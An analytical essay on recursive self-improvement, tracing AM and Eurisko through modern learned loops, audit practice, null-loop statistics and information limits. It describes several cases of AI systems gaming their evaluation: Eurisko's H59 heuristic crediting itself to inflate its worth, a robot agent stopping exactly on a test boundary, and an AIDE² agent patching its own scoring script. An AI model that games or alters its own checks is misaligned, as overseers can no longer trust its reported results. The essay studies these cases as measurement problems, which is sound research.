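# What would show that learned self-improvement has passed the plateau of symbolic systems

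## Where symbolic self-improvement stopped and how a learned loop works

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system helps produce a better version of itself, which then helps produce the next. In practice, this is a loop in which the system proposes changes to itself or new data to learn from. An evaluator, which may be a test, a written rule or another model, judges the proposals. The system keeps some of them, and the next round starts from the result.

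Researchers have built both symbolic and learned self-improvement loops. The symbolic loops of the 1970s and 1980s worked on concepts and rules that a programmer had written by hand. The main part of a learned loop is a neural network, which got its abilities from data and now helps to make its own training data, code or successor. The best-known symbolic programs, AM and Eurisko, improved for a while and then stopped. Learned loops also improve, often by a good deal, but whether they have overcome what stopped the symbolic programs depends on what that was, so this section starts with the symbolic programs.

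### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote AM as his doctoral project at Stanford. The program explored elementary mathematics, proposing new concepts and conjectures but never proving anything. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) started it with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union, deletion and equality, and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb about what is worth trying. Each concept was a record with some 25 slots (such as definition, examples, generalisations and worth), most of them blank. AM only ever chose a slot and tried to fill it, which often meant creating a new concept with blank slots of its own.

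One of AM's heuristics was to weaken any condition that almost nothing satisfies. Lenat (1979), in *AM article for AI Handbook*, traces the program's most important step to this rule. AM tested pairs of objects for set equality, found very few equal pairs, and so generalised equality. One of the weaker versions meant "has the same length as", which is a rough precursor of number. AM then derived addition from the union of sets, multiplication by four separate routes, and the divisors of a number by running multiplication backwards. Another heuristic was to look at extreme cases, so AM sorted numbers by how many divisors they have. It found none with zero, only the number 1 with one, 24 examples with exactly two, and 11 with three, all of which were perfect squares. Lenat, who was watching, typed in the name "Primes" for the numbers with two. AM later conjectured that every number factors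 into primes in only one way, and that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, which is Goldbach's conjecture.

AM did all this in a couple of hours and defined about 300 new concepts, roughly half of which were already well known to mathematicians.

*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), citing interviews with Lenat, reports that AM began to falter after its first 200 or so discoveries. It started defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. The share of its new concepts that were good, which Lenat called the hit rate, fell from 62.5% to under 10%. AM never mastered remainders, "greater than" or exponentiation, and it got no further in number theory.

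Lenat's first explanation was that AM's new concepts were too different from the ones its heuristics were written for. Those 250 heuristics were designed for sets and were of little use for primes. AM could discover a new field but could not produce heuristics for working in it. When Lenat added a few by hand, the hit rate rose slightly.

### Eurisko

The obvious remedy was to let the program write its own heuristics. Lenat was already working on Eurisko in 1976, when Stanford accepted the AM thesis. Eurisko represented each heuristic as a concept with slots, so that the rules for generalising, specialising and rating concepts would also apply to heuristics.

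Lenat's *EURISKO* describes one such edit from start to finish. A rule labelled H12 had succeeded many times, and another rule recommended generalising whatever succeeds often. The program, Eurisko, made a variant of H12 by changing an AND in its conditions to an OR. The variant passed its first, rough relevance check much more often than the original but was actually relevant no more often. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new rules, each of which would have blocked the mistake. Two survived a trial period, including a rule against changing AND to OR in a heuristic's conditions. This is self-improvement in a fairly strict sense, because the program changed how it would look for later changes.

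Eurisko's results across eight domains were uneven. In three-dimensional chip design, it designed a simple device that computes two logical functions at once. It never played Go very well. In LISP, the language it was written in, it exposed a bug in the equality test but also picked up operations that destroyed its own working environment. In some 500 hours on mathematics, it produced about 200 concepts that Lenat agreed were interesting, 11 of them heuristics, but no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It could also edit the control code that chose what it worked on next, but every attempt led to bugs.

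Eurisko is best known for its success at Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Its fleet won the national tournament in 1981 with 96 ships, most of them slow and thickly armoured with many small weapons, while most opponents brought about 20 large ships with huge guns. The organisers changed the rules and, by Lenat's account to Johnson, published the final version only a week or so before the 1982 event. Eurisko won again, in part because a general principle from the first year, that the best design is usually nearly but not quite extreme, still held. The organisers then told Lenat that another win would end the tournament, and he did not enter again.

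Eurisko's two wins against human opponents are better evidence than AM ever had, but Lenat had a large part in them. He entered 146 concepts describing the game by hand and supplied a decent starting fleet. The search took 1,300 hours of machine time, and every 12 hours or so he read through the output, deleted the heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded the ones he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and the program 40%, and added that neither could have won alone. He also acknowledged that most of what the program found was loopholes in the rules, with little bearing on real ships. For example, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first hit then left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

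Eurisko's work on Traveller also came to an end. In one run, Eurisko gave the game its own list of tasks. The list shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and after some days Eurisko merged it back into the general list for games.

The most quoted episode concerns a heuristic called H59. Eurisko gave each concept and rule a worth between 0 and 1,000, and raised a rule's worth when it led to good discoveries. H59 quickly rose to 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement and could not at first see why it scored so high. It was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a conjecture of high worth. This type of trick was hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of Eurisko's code, including any safeguard Lenat might put there. He eventually set aside a small protected section that the rest of the system could not modify.

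### Why the method worked on mathematics and failed on heuristics

Getting Eurisko to write useful heuristics took about six years, far longer than Lenat had expected, and the difficulty changed his view of AM. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown shift the explanation from the heuristics to the representation, the notation that holds the concepts.

AM worked by editing short LISP programs. Its definition of "a set of sets", for example, was a two-line test that the object is a set and that each of its members is also a set. Replacing "set" with "list" gives a test for lists of lists, which is a good new concept. Edits like this produced good concepts so often because LISP has deep roots in mathematics, and many useful mathematical ideas are very short programs in it. Length matters because 20 basic symbols can form 8,000 strings of three symbols but about 10^39 strings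 of thirty. A program that makes nearly blind edits will often find good ideas among the three-symbol strings, but almost never among the thirty-symbol ones.

As AM ran, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and a smaller share of the new ones were good. Heuristics were long from the start. Each had an IF part and a THEN part, some of them over a page of code, and most small edits to code that long break it. Lenat got Eurisko working by replacing the two parts with dozens of narrower slots, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Good variants then became common again. Eurisko eventually proposed new kinds of slot, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but for years Lenat himself redesigned the notation whenever the loop stalled.

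Lenat himself called part of the argument for this diagnosis circular, because he had drawn his conditions for success from the same runs he then used them to explain. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, made a more basic objection, that the program's techniques were obscure, however impressive its performance, and that a field cannot build on work whose theoretical content is unclear. For decades almost nobody could check the programs themselves. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding both in a public archive in November 2023, among files that had been password-protected until Lenat's death. Another enthusiast has since got Eurisko running.

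Kenneth Haase at MIT rebuilt the system as a program called Cyrano. Haase (1986), in *Discovery Systems*, accepts the point about LISP but finds it incomplete. A good starting notation gets a program going, but the program can continue only if each new concept is in a form that the same machinery can take as input for the next cycle, and AM sometimes broke this condition. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, illustrates this with CANONIZE, the operation that led to numbers. CANONIZE took lists of the same length and replaced every element with the symbol T, so a list of five things became five T's, which worked well as a stand-in for the number five. But CANONIZE could recognise only a handful of patterns in lists, and a row of identical T's has none of them, so the operation was of no further use after this one major discovery. By calling the result "Numbers", Lenat supplied the connection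 that the program had not represented.

These accounts are more compatible than their order of publication suggests. AM had a source of good proposals that worked near its starting point, but its successes took it away from that point, and it had no way to renew the source. Eurisko could renew its source a little, with a person's help.

### A learned loop, step by step

A neural network does not keep its concepts in a hand-designed notation, and training changes the network itself, so a different network makes the proposals in each round. This removes the obstacle Lenat and Brown described, at least in its original form.

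A simple learned loop for mathematics problems goes like this:

1. The model answers. It receives, say, 10,000 problems and writes eight attempts at each. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
2. An evaluator filters. If the final answers are known in advance, a short program can compare them with the model's. For computer code the evaluator may run tests, for formal proofs it may be a proof checker, and for essays it is usually another model acting as judge.
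3. The model trains on what passed. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that text like the accepted attempts becomes more probable.
4. The next round begins with the adjusted model, on the same problems or on new ones.

Reinforcement learning is a common variant in which each round has the same structure. The evaluator scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

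The useful problems for this loop are those the model solves only some of the time. Suppose the model has a chance p of solving a given problem on one attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of eight attempts passes the filter is 1 − (1 − p)^8. For p = 0.1 this is about 57%, so a problem that the model usually gets wrong will still often yield a correct solution to train on. For p = 0.001 it is under 1%, and for p = 0 it is zero, however many rounds one runs. When p is close to 1, nearly every attempt passes, and the model trains on what it already does. As the model improves, fewer problems remain useful unless someone or something provides harder ones.

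Other loops edit an agent's code instead of the model's weights. An agent here is a language model and the software around it: the instructions it receives, the tools it can call, and the program that controls when to run a test or try again. In each round, the model proposes a change to that software, the evaluator runs the changed agent on a set of tasks, and the loop keeps the versions that score well. Many designs also keep weaker versions in an archive, because further changes to a weak version sometimes produce a good one.

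Loops of this kind resemble Eurisko more closely. A person can read each change and undo it. If the loop can edit the code that writes its proposals, a change can make later changes better, as a new heuristic could in Eurisko, or it can break the loop altogether, as edits to Eurisko's control code did. If the loop can edit its evaluator, it can repeat H59's trick, and Lenat's fix still applies, which is to put the evaluator where the loop cannot write. But unless some other process also trains the model, every round uses the same fixed network, and improving the software can only get so much out of it.

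### Plateaus and relocated failures

A learning system has reached a plateau when further rounds bring no real gain unless people add something. A high score is not enough to show a real gain, since H59 had an excellent score without producing one. AM reached a plateau after its first few hundred concepts. Whether Eurisko reached one is less clear, because people were adding to it the whole time.

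A learned loop can get past the obstacle that stopped AM and still plateau because it has used up something else that it cannot renew. This is a relocated failure, with the same kind of cause as AM's but in another part of the system. It can occur in at least four places.

If the evaluator is a judge model that slightly prefers long and confident answers, the loop trains the answering model to write longer and more confident ones. After some rounds, the judge's scores are still rising but the share of correct answers has stopped changing. The judge is being fooled by the model it helps to train, a failure similar to H59's.

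A loop can run out of useful tasks even when its evaluator is perfect. If it runs on a fixed set of school-level problems, it will eventually solve nearly all of them and have nothing left to learn from, much as Eurisko did when its Traveller list emptied. Generating new tasks by machine helps only within the range of tasks the generator can produce. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat (1983) gave the classic example of a discovery program that experiments inside a simulator of Newton's physics. The program may rediscover Newton's laws, perhaps in an elegant new form, but it will never discover relativity, because relativity is false in the simulator.

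Failure in the starting model is harder to see because it looks like success until the improvement stops. The same loop might run on two models, only the first of which picked up the habit of going back to check its work from its original training text. The filter rewards that habit, so the first model improves for many rounds while the second barely improves. The loop is bringing out something the first model already had, and the improvement will stop when there is no more to bring out. AM similarly drew on what was already in LISP.

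People also repair learned systems during training. In the fourth of six rounds, for example, a model may start repeating itself or exploiting a gap in the tests. Engineers then go back to the third round, remove the bad data, fix the tests and start again from there. The curve in the final report rises smoothly through all six rounds and doesn't show the repair. Lenat made similar repairs to Eurisko on his morning visits, and we know of them only because he wrote them down.

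Escaping the plateau, as opposed to relocating it, would mean that further rounds keep producing real gains and that the loop itself renews whatever it uses up. No finite run can show that this will continue forever, so a claim of escape always covers a limited range of rounds, tasks and computing budget.

### What counts as evidence of escape

An observation is evidence of escape only if it is much likelier under escape than under relocated failure. This is the ordinary rule for weighing evidence between two hypotheses. If E is the observation,

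odds of escape after seeing E = odds before × P(E | escape) / P(E | relocated failure).

By this rule, rising scores in the first few rounds are weak evidence, because a loop that is about to stall is almost as likely to show them as one that has passed the plateau. AM, which later stalled, had a hit rate of 62.5% at the start. If the probability of rising scores is 0.95 for a loop that has passed the plateau and 0.9 for one that is about to stall, seeing them raises the odds that the loop has passed it by only about a twentieth, which is too little to convince someone who doubted it before.

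The rule is stricter than it looks because relocated failure covers several hypotheses. Suppose the four places above are equally probable, and an experiment uses an evaluator so reliable that the result would have a probability of only 0.05 if the evaluator were the weak part. The result may still have a probability of 0.9 if the tasks are about to run out, if the starting model already had the ability, or if engineers fixed the run. The average over the four is then about 0.69. If escape also gives the result a probability of 0.9, the ratio is only 1.3. It would have been 18 if the result had a probability of 0.05 under all four. These numbers are invented, but in real experiments too, ruling out one place where a loop could be failing, however thoroughly, changes the odds very little while the others remain possible.

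Repetition does not solve this problem. Ten rising curves from ten loops with the same flawed judge are close to a single observation, so their ratios can't be multiplied as if they were independent. Eurisko's second tournament win is stronger evidence than a repeat under the same rules would have been, because a fleet built only on the old loopholes would probably have lost under the new ones. It is much weaker evidence against the possibility that the missing ingredient was Lenat, since he was there both times.

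## What kind of claim a rising score supports

Eurisko's tournament wins showed that the program had helped to design a good fleet, but not that it had become better at writing heuristics, which was the point of the project. Papers on learned loops can confuse the same two things, because a better result and a better way of getting results both appear as a rising score. Wen (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, separates gains on tasks from lasting abilities and from better procedures for making updates. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, distinguish five claims, work out which experiment each one needs, and count how often researchers run it.

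### Five claims

Suppose a loop edits a coding agent for ten rounds, and the agent's score on a set of programming tasks goes from 50% to 65%.

The weakest claim is that the final agent is better than the one the loop started with, which Chen and colleagues call a product claim. To support it, researchers run both agents with the same budget on tasks that the loop never used to choose anything, and use a grader that does not share the errors of the loop's evaluator. The claim does not depend on what happened in the ten rounds, so it would hold even if a person had written the final agent by hand.

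A test of the final agent can't show whether gains accumulated over the rounds. The score would be the same if all 15 points had come in round two and the eight later rounds had added nothing. To support a claim of accumulation, researchers need to test the version kept after each round, always on the same set of fresh tasks.

A loop is repeatable if running it again from the start would produce another gain. Showing this takes at least two full runs, with a proper test of what each one produced and a report of how much the results vary. Testing the final agent ten times with different random seeds takes much less compute, but it measures how consistent that one agent is. It doesn't show whether the loop is reliable or succeeded once by chance. Two successful runs show that the gain has recurred, but a claim about how often it will recur requires more runs.

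A better improver means that whatever proposes changes to the agent has become better at proposing them. Researchers can check for this with a swap test, in which they give an earlier and a later improver the same starting agent and the same budget, then test the resulting agents. The original score curve can't show whether the improver got better, because the agent and the improver changed together. Gains may shrink as the agent's score nears 100%, even while the improver is getting better. They may also grow without any change in the improver if the agent reaches a stage where improvements are easy to find.

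The final claim, compounding, is that the improver's advantage keeps growing. Supporting it requires a series of swap tests over a stated number of rounds and a report of the total resources used, not just a few rounds of accelerating scores.

A loop can satisfy a later claim without satisfying all the earlier ones. It can reliably end with a gain even if the gain arrives at a different round in each run. A later improver can also beat an earlier one from a common start even if the run that produced it made no steady progress. A loop with a fixed improver can satisfy the claims of product, accumulation and repeatability, and many useful systems do. The product claim gives very little evidence that a system has passed the plateau, since AM was about to stall when, after a couple of hours, it had far more good concepts than it started with.

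### Development signal and audit

All five claims depend on the distinction between a development signal and an audit. The development signal is the set of scores the loop uses to decide what to keep. An audit is a measurement that played no part in those decisions and does not share the evaluator's errors.

Researchers can easily spoil an audit by accident. If they run all ten versions of an agent on a test set and report the best one, they have used the test set to choose a version, so it is now part of the development signal. The grader matters as well as the tasks, because a grading model that gave long answers higher scores during the loop will do the same on new questions.

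A robotics loop built by Jiaming Wang is one of the more extreme cases that Chen and colleagues describe. It accepted a change to the robot's skills only after replays, paired trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task. It kept accepting changes over 123 rounds, but the robot never succeeded at the target task. The test for reaching used a spherical boundary, and the agent had learned to stop exactly on its surface. People also repaired the surrounding software about twice for every change the loop accepted.

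More often the gain is real but smaller than it looked. A loop called the Mendel Gödel Machine raised a coding agent from 50.8% to 93.2% on the 60 tasks it used for selection. On two held-out coding benchmarks, the same agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points. That is still a good result, but nobody could have inferred its size from the scores on the selection tasks. In 24 of the studies that Chen and colleagues examined, the researchers themselves report a gain that carried over to an audit only partly or not at all. Many other papers do not report both sets of scores in a form that would reveal the problem.

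### What researchers report

To find out how common audits are, Chen and colleagues searched a preprint server on 17 October 2026 for papers with "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant in the title or abstract. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. After they removed surveys, position papers, pure theory and similar work, 114 studies remained that had run a loop and described the outcome. The main figures cover the 90 of these that call their own loop recursive self-improvement.

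Chen and colleagues used an assistant based on a language model to read each paper and propose codes for 30 items per study. To measure its errors, they had a human coder work through a random sample of 30 studies without seeing the assistant's answers. A third reader then settled the 177 disagreements without knowing which answers were the assistant's. The third reader sided with the human 174 times, so the assistant had got about 19% of the codes in the sample wrong. Chen and colleagues tightened their rules and recoded the affected items, again with the assistant's help, but for most studies no human has checked the individual codes.

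The table shows the results for the 90 studies beside those for the human-checked sample. That sample has 29 studies, because one was dropped after it turned out never to have run its loop. It includes a few papers that mention recursive self-improvement only as a motivation.

| What the paper reports | 90 studies | 29 human-checked studies |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 41% |
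| Audit across rounds or checkpoints | 43% | 45% |
| Comparison on a matched budget | 37% | 34% |
| Two or more audited reruns of the loop | 22% | 14% |
| Null control, such as shuffled feedback | 19% | 28% |
| Acceptance rule that allows for noise | 19% | 14% |

Judging by the sample, the 60% for clean evaluation, the figure that matters most, is probably too high, while the figure for null controls may be too low. With only 29 studies, the sample is imprecise (its 41% has a 95% interval from 26% to 59%), but both columns show far fewer audited reruns than clean tests of the final product.

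Running a self-improvement loop takes a lot of computation. For almost any loop, the original system might have gained as much by using the same computation to make more attempts and keeping the best. Comparing the two on the same computing budget tests this. Nearly all the studies (87%) compare their loop with something, but most of those don't show that both sides had the same budget.

Audited reruns are rare because each run may involve training models or paying for thousands of agent attempts. Almost three quarters of the 90 studies report a single run or do not say how many they made. Of the 45 studies that claim gains accumulate, 27 audited their loop across rounds or checkpoints.

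These percentages describe what papers report, and a researcher may have run a control without reporting it. A missing control is also not evidence that the loop failed. The search missed work that doesn't use the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Chen and colleagues coded 20 well-known works on self-improvement, most of them from outside the search, and found audited reruns in five.

### A loop that improves nothing

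The missing controls matter more because a loop's curve isn't flat even when its proposals bring no improvement. Chen and colleagues show this with what they call a null loop, in which every proposal is exactly as good as the system the loop started with.

The loop scores the starting system and then N proposals, one at a time. Whenever a proposal scores higher than the current best, it becomes the new best. All the systems have the same true quality, and each score is that quality plus independent random noise.

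Consider the moment when the loop scores proposal number i. Counting the starting system, it has now scored i + 1 systems. It accepts the new one only if that score is the highest so far. Since all the systems are equally good, each of the i + 1 scores is equally likely to be the highest, and the chance of acceptance is 1/(i + 1). The first proposal has a chance of 1/2, the second 1/3, and the last 1/(N + 1). Adding these up gives

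expected number of accepted changes = 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(N + 1),

which is the sum of 1/i for i from 2 to N + 1. For 25 proposals it is 2.9, for 99 it is 4.2, and for 1,000 it is 6.5. The sum grows very slowly, and about half of the acceptances expected from 99 proposals come in the first ten.

The false gain follows from the same picture. At the end, the loop holds whichever of the N + 1 systems got the luckiest score. The starting system's score was, on average, neither lucky nor unlucky. If the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ,

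expected false gain = σ × m(N + 1),

where m(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For 100 draws, m is 2.51. So if a benchmark score varies by about two percentage points from one measurement to the next, a loop that tries 99 useless changes will on average accept four of them and report a gain of five points. The plot will look convincing too, because the score of the current best can never go down under this rule.

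The more candidates a loop scores, the more luck can raise its best score, however few rounds it takes. A loop that tries 20 candidates in each of five rounds has 100 chances to be lucky. An unbiased audit removes this effect, because a winner that was only lucky has an expected gain of zero on a fresh measurement.

Real loops show this kind of luck. In a system called Athanor, researchers rescored 23 candidates that had come out best. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, where chance alone would give 11 or 12. Testing each candidate several times can guard against this, as can requiring a margin that accounts for how often the loop has already used the same tasks. Chen and colleagues report that REUSE, a rule of the second kind, cut the share of false acceptances from as much as 20.7% to zero in its developers' experiments.

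### The null loop and AIDE²

AIDE², a system from Weco AI, is a good test case because its developers published the details of the run. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two nested loops.

In the inner loop, an AI research agent receives existing code, a number to improve (such as a model's accuracy) and a fixed sum of money. It writes a new version of the code, runs it, gets a public score, chooses a version to build on and writes another. When the money runs out, the agent submits the version it selects as best, and the system scores that version on private data the agent had no access to.

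In the outer loop, a second agent reads the earlier versions of the research agent and their grades, then rewrites the code of the current best one. The rewritten agent attempts every task in a set that covers machine-learning engineering, algorithms for hard combinatorial problems, and the software that surrounds language models. It runs each task several times to reduce noise, and its grade is the average of its private scores. If that grade beats the current best, the new version becomes the starting point for the next rewrite. Every version gets the same amount of money for each task, so it can't raise its grade just by spending more.

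The models did not change during the run. Claude Opus 4.7 powered the outer agent, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash powered the inner one. The outer agent was Weco's production research agent, the product of two years of human work, and it also stayed the same. Each accepted rewrite became the starting point for the next edit, but the outer agent made every edit. A rising grade in this run therefore can't support the claim that the improver got better. A separate experiment that put an evolved agent in the outer loop was inconclusive.

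In this design, the inner agent never sees the private scores, so they are close to an audit of its work. This was useful, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that the outer loop rejected had beaten the current best on the public score. But the outer loop uses the private scores to choose among rewrites, so they are its development signal, and the final winner's private score is biased upward, like any score used to choose the winner.

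The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. The loop accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. Two further runs of the same procedure accepted two and four rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues present the seven acceptances as evidence of a sustained trend.

A null loop with 99 proposals would accept 4.2 on average. It would accept seven or more about 11% of the time, which is unusual but not remarkable. Of the two repeat runs, one accepted fewer than the average and the other almost exactly the average. The three runs accepted 13 changes in total, and if they were all the same length, we would expect 12.6 from noise alone.

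The size of the rise is more informative than the count, but only if one knows how noisy the grade is. If the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.03, a null loop would produce the whole rise of 0.075 on average, since 0.03 × 2.51 is 0.075. If the standard deviation were 0.02, the average false gain would be 0.050, and chance could fairly easily produce the remaining 0.025.

Srikanth and colleagues give no figure for this noise, but they describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 between two grades as within it. If the standard deviation were as low as 0.007, the expected false gain would be 0.018, a quarter of the rise. On MLE-Bench, one of their held-out benchmarks, an agent's average score over 22 tasks had a standard error between 0.005 and 0.011. Noise of that size would account for between a sixth and a little over a third of the rise. The tasks are different, so this comparison is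 rough, but it suggests that much of the gain was real.

The comparison with a null loop is inexact, partly because proposals that crashed received no grade, so fewer than 99 proposals could have been accepted by luck. The paper does not state how many crashed, but even if 40 had, the expected number of acceptances would fall only from 4.2 to 3.7, and the noise needed to explain the whole rise would increase only from 0.030 to 0.032.

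Correlated errors are harder to allow for because they can either shrink or enlarge the false gain. All versions are graded on the same tasks, so if those tasks inflate every version's grade equally, the shared error cancels when the loop compares two grades. In the extreme case where all errors are identical, a null loop accepts nothing. But a rewrite inherits most of its code from the current best version. If that version does well because of a quirk that suits these particular tasks, its descendants keep the quirk and can add others. The false gain can then grow well beyond what independent noise would produce.

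The null loop also assumes that useless proposals are harmless, but many of AIDE²'s were worse than the versions they would have replaced. Among the rejected rewrites that Srikanth and colleagues list, one scored 0.090 below the current best and several others scored between 0.02 and 0.08 below. Proposals that bad are unlikely to be accepted by chance, so noise alone should have produced fewer than 4.2 acceptances.

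The timing of the acceptances supports the same conclusion. Independent noise should produce most of its acceptances early, and a null loop would average only 1.3 from step 28 onwards, whereas AIDE² had five. However, choosing step 28 as the cutoff relies on having seen where the acceptances fell. Counting from halfway through the run gives a weaker contrast, with two acceptances against an expected 0.7. Inherited quirks would also produce late acceptances.

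The scoring script for one of the tasks failed on every test case if a single case failed, and the final agent contained a small patch that stopped this. Srikanth and colleagues treat the patch as a repair and point out that the agent could have exploited the fault instead, but Chen and colleagues list it as a compromised audit. The patch may well have been harmless, but an agent under test had changed how its own work was scored, so the first and last grades may not be on quite the same scale.

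The number of acceptances is nearly worthless as evidence, and the rise in the grade is suggestive at best. Most of the evidence for AIDE² comes from its held-out tests, where the final agent improved on the starting agent and matched or beat the production agent on four benchmarks not used in selection. A null loop would be expected to gain nothing on these tests. They support a product claim for one run, but the final agents of the two repeat runs were not run on these tests, so it is still unknown whether the loop would reliably produce another agent as good.

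## What a loop takes in from outside

The AIDE² run trained no model, but it relied on a set of tasks, a grader with private data and two commercial language models, all of which people had supplied. Whether such a loop improves without outside data depends on which of these one counts as outside data. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define self-improvement as repeated improvement without continuous human supervision, and they allow the loop to use teacher models, verifiers and reward models. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, describe a scientific agent that reads instruments and runs experiments by itself. Much of what this agent learned would come from outside, even though it would need little human labour.

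### What can enter

Most inputs have a part that is in place before the first round and a part that can still reach the model later.

| Input | In place at the start | What can keep flowing |
|---|---|---|
| Seed tasks | A list of problems or topics | New problems, if people add them |
| Reference answers | A file of answers | A verdict on each attempt |
| Program that runs code | The program | A result for each new piece of code |
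| Rules of a game | The rules | The outcome of each new game |
| Judge trained on human preferences | The judge's weights | A score for each new answer |
| Stronger model | Its weights | Whole solutions, explanations or scores |
| Checkpoint choice on a benchmark | The benchmark | A choice each time someone compares versions |
| Human repairs | Nothing | New code, data or rules |

Some outside inputs are easy to overlook. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) introduces a method in which a model writes its own problems and answers, but researchers choose the list of topics by hand. Choosing a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by its benchmark score also brings in outside information, and the benchmark can then no longer serve as an audit. A choice among 16 checkpoints adds at most log₂ 16 = 4 bits, but it can make a loop whose scores rose and then fell look like one whose scores only rose.

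Human repairs can be part of a loop's design. *Veritas* (2026) describes a loop that improves a system for writing verifiers. In each of 32 rounds, either a model or the researchers proposed an edit, and the loop kept it only if it improved the verifiers' agreement with official labels on a validation set. It kept four edits. The loop relied on both the labels and the researchers' ideas throughout.

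### The argument from the data processing inequality

The case against closed loops rests on a theorem about mutual information. The mutual information I(X;Z) is how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about X, measured in bits. If X is a fair coin toss, I(X;Z) is one bit when Z is an accurate report of that toss and zero when Z is a different toss.

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the theorem to self-training. Let X be whatever in the world makes answers right or wrong, and let Z_t be the model after t rounds. The model writes training data D_t, and training on that data produces the next model. If nothing else enters, the facts can influence the new model only through the old one:

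X → Z_t → D_t → Z_{t+1}.

The data processing inequality holds for any chain of this form and gives

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t).

The data consist of the old model's output and the random choices it makes when picking words. Those choices are independent of X, so they carry no information about it. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound for loops that continue training from the old weights, as most real loops do.

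Zenil and colleagues show that in a closed loop, where each model trains only to imitate its predecessor's output, the best possible successor is an exact copy. With limited samples, the successor is usually worse. In their simplest case, each generation takes its frequencies from N random draws from the previous one. The chance that two draws differ, a measure of diversity, is then multiplied on average by 1 − 1/N each round. With 1,000 draws per round, about 10% of this diversity is lost after 100 rounds.

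Li and colleagues saw a similar drift in a judge model that they trained repeatedly on its own verdicts. The answers it judged stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each time, until it rejected nearly everything, though its individual critiques still looked plausible.

A loop can make nearly all its own data without being closed. Zenil and colleagues consider a model that mixes a share of true data into each update. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds, when the outside share has also fallen to 1%. If the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. "99% synthetic" therefore poorly describes how much a loop depends on outside data, because the total over all rounds matters more than the share in any one round.

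### Making held information usable

The inequality limits how much information a model has about X, but not how much of that information the model can use. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, so factoring it adds no information in this sense, though it may take an enormous amount of computation.

Zenil and colleagues give a small example with exact numbers. A list has n positions, one of which holds a 1 and the rest 0. The full list determines where the 1 is, but a program with time to inspect only b positions learns, on average,

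log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) × log₂(n − b) bits.

Inspecting half of a list of 1,024 positions yields 5.5 bits, and inspecting all of it yields 10. More computation makes more of the information in the same list available.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the standard measures miss this because they assume an observer with unlimited computing power. By those measures, AlphaZero, which learned chess from the rules alone, would have learned almost nothing. Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict cellular automata, which are rows of 64 two-valued cells that a fixed rule updates 48 times. The models quickly mastered rule 15, made no progress on rule 30, and kept improving on rule 54 as they trained for longer. The three rules are about equally short, so a rule's length did not determine how much there was to learn from running it.

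This reply is strongest in mathematics, where the axioms already determine whether a proof is valid. A closed loop might make a lot of progress there. But however long it computed, it could not find the boiling point of a new compound if nothing in its training data determined that value.

Majority voting is a simple way to use information a model already has. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 60% of its attempts and its mistakes are scattered over many different answers. The most common of eight answers is then right more often than a single attempt, and training on it makes the model more reliable, which *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls sharpening. If the most common answer is wrong, training on it reinforces the error. *On-Policy Self-Training* acknowledges that its own method checks whether answers are consistent rather than correct, and that it can only amplify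 knowledge the model already has.

### How much a verdict carries

A verifier changes the bound itself. If S is a signal that the model's own output does not fully determine, Li and colleagues obtain

I(X; Z_{t+1}) ≤ I(X; Z_t) + I(X; S | Z_t).

The last term is the information the signal gives about X beyond what the model already holds. A pass/fail verdict has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. A round with 10,000 tasks and eight answers to each therefore brings in at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, about as much as three or four pages of plain text.

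The real amount is lower. If a fraction p of the answers pass, the average verdict carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits,

which reaches one only when p is one half. At a pass rate of 10%, the limit for the whole round is 4.7 kilobytes. At 99% it is 0.8 kilobytes. Repeated answers reduce it further, because if all eight attempts at a problem end in the same number, checking them eight times reveals no more than checking once. In terms of bits, this is why a fixed set of tasks runs out even under a perfect verifier. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, find a similar pattern in the guarantees they can prove for such loops. A better model has more of its answers accepted and so gets more training data for the next round, but the guaranteed performance still levels off below a perfect score.

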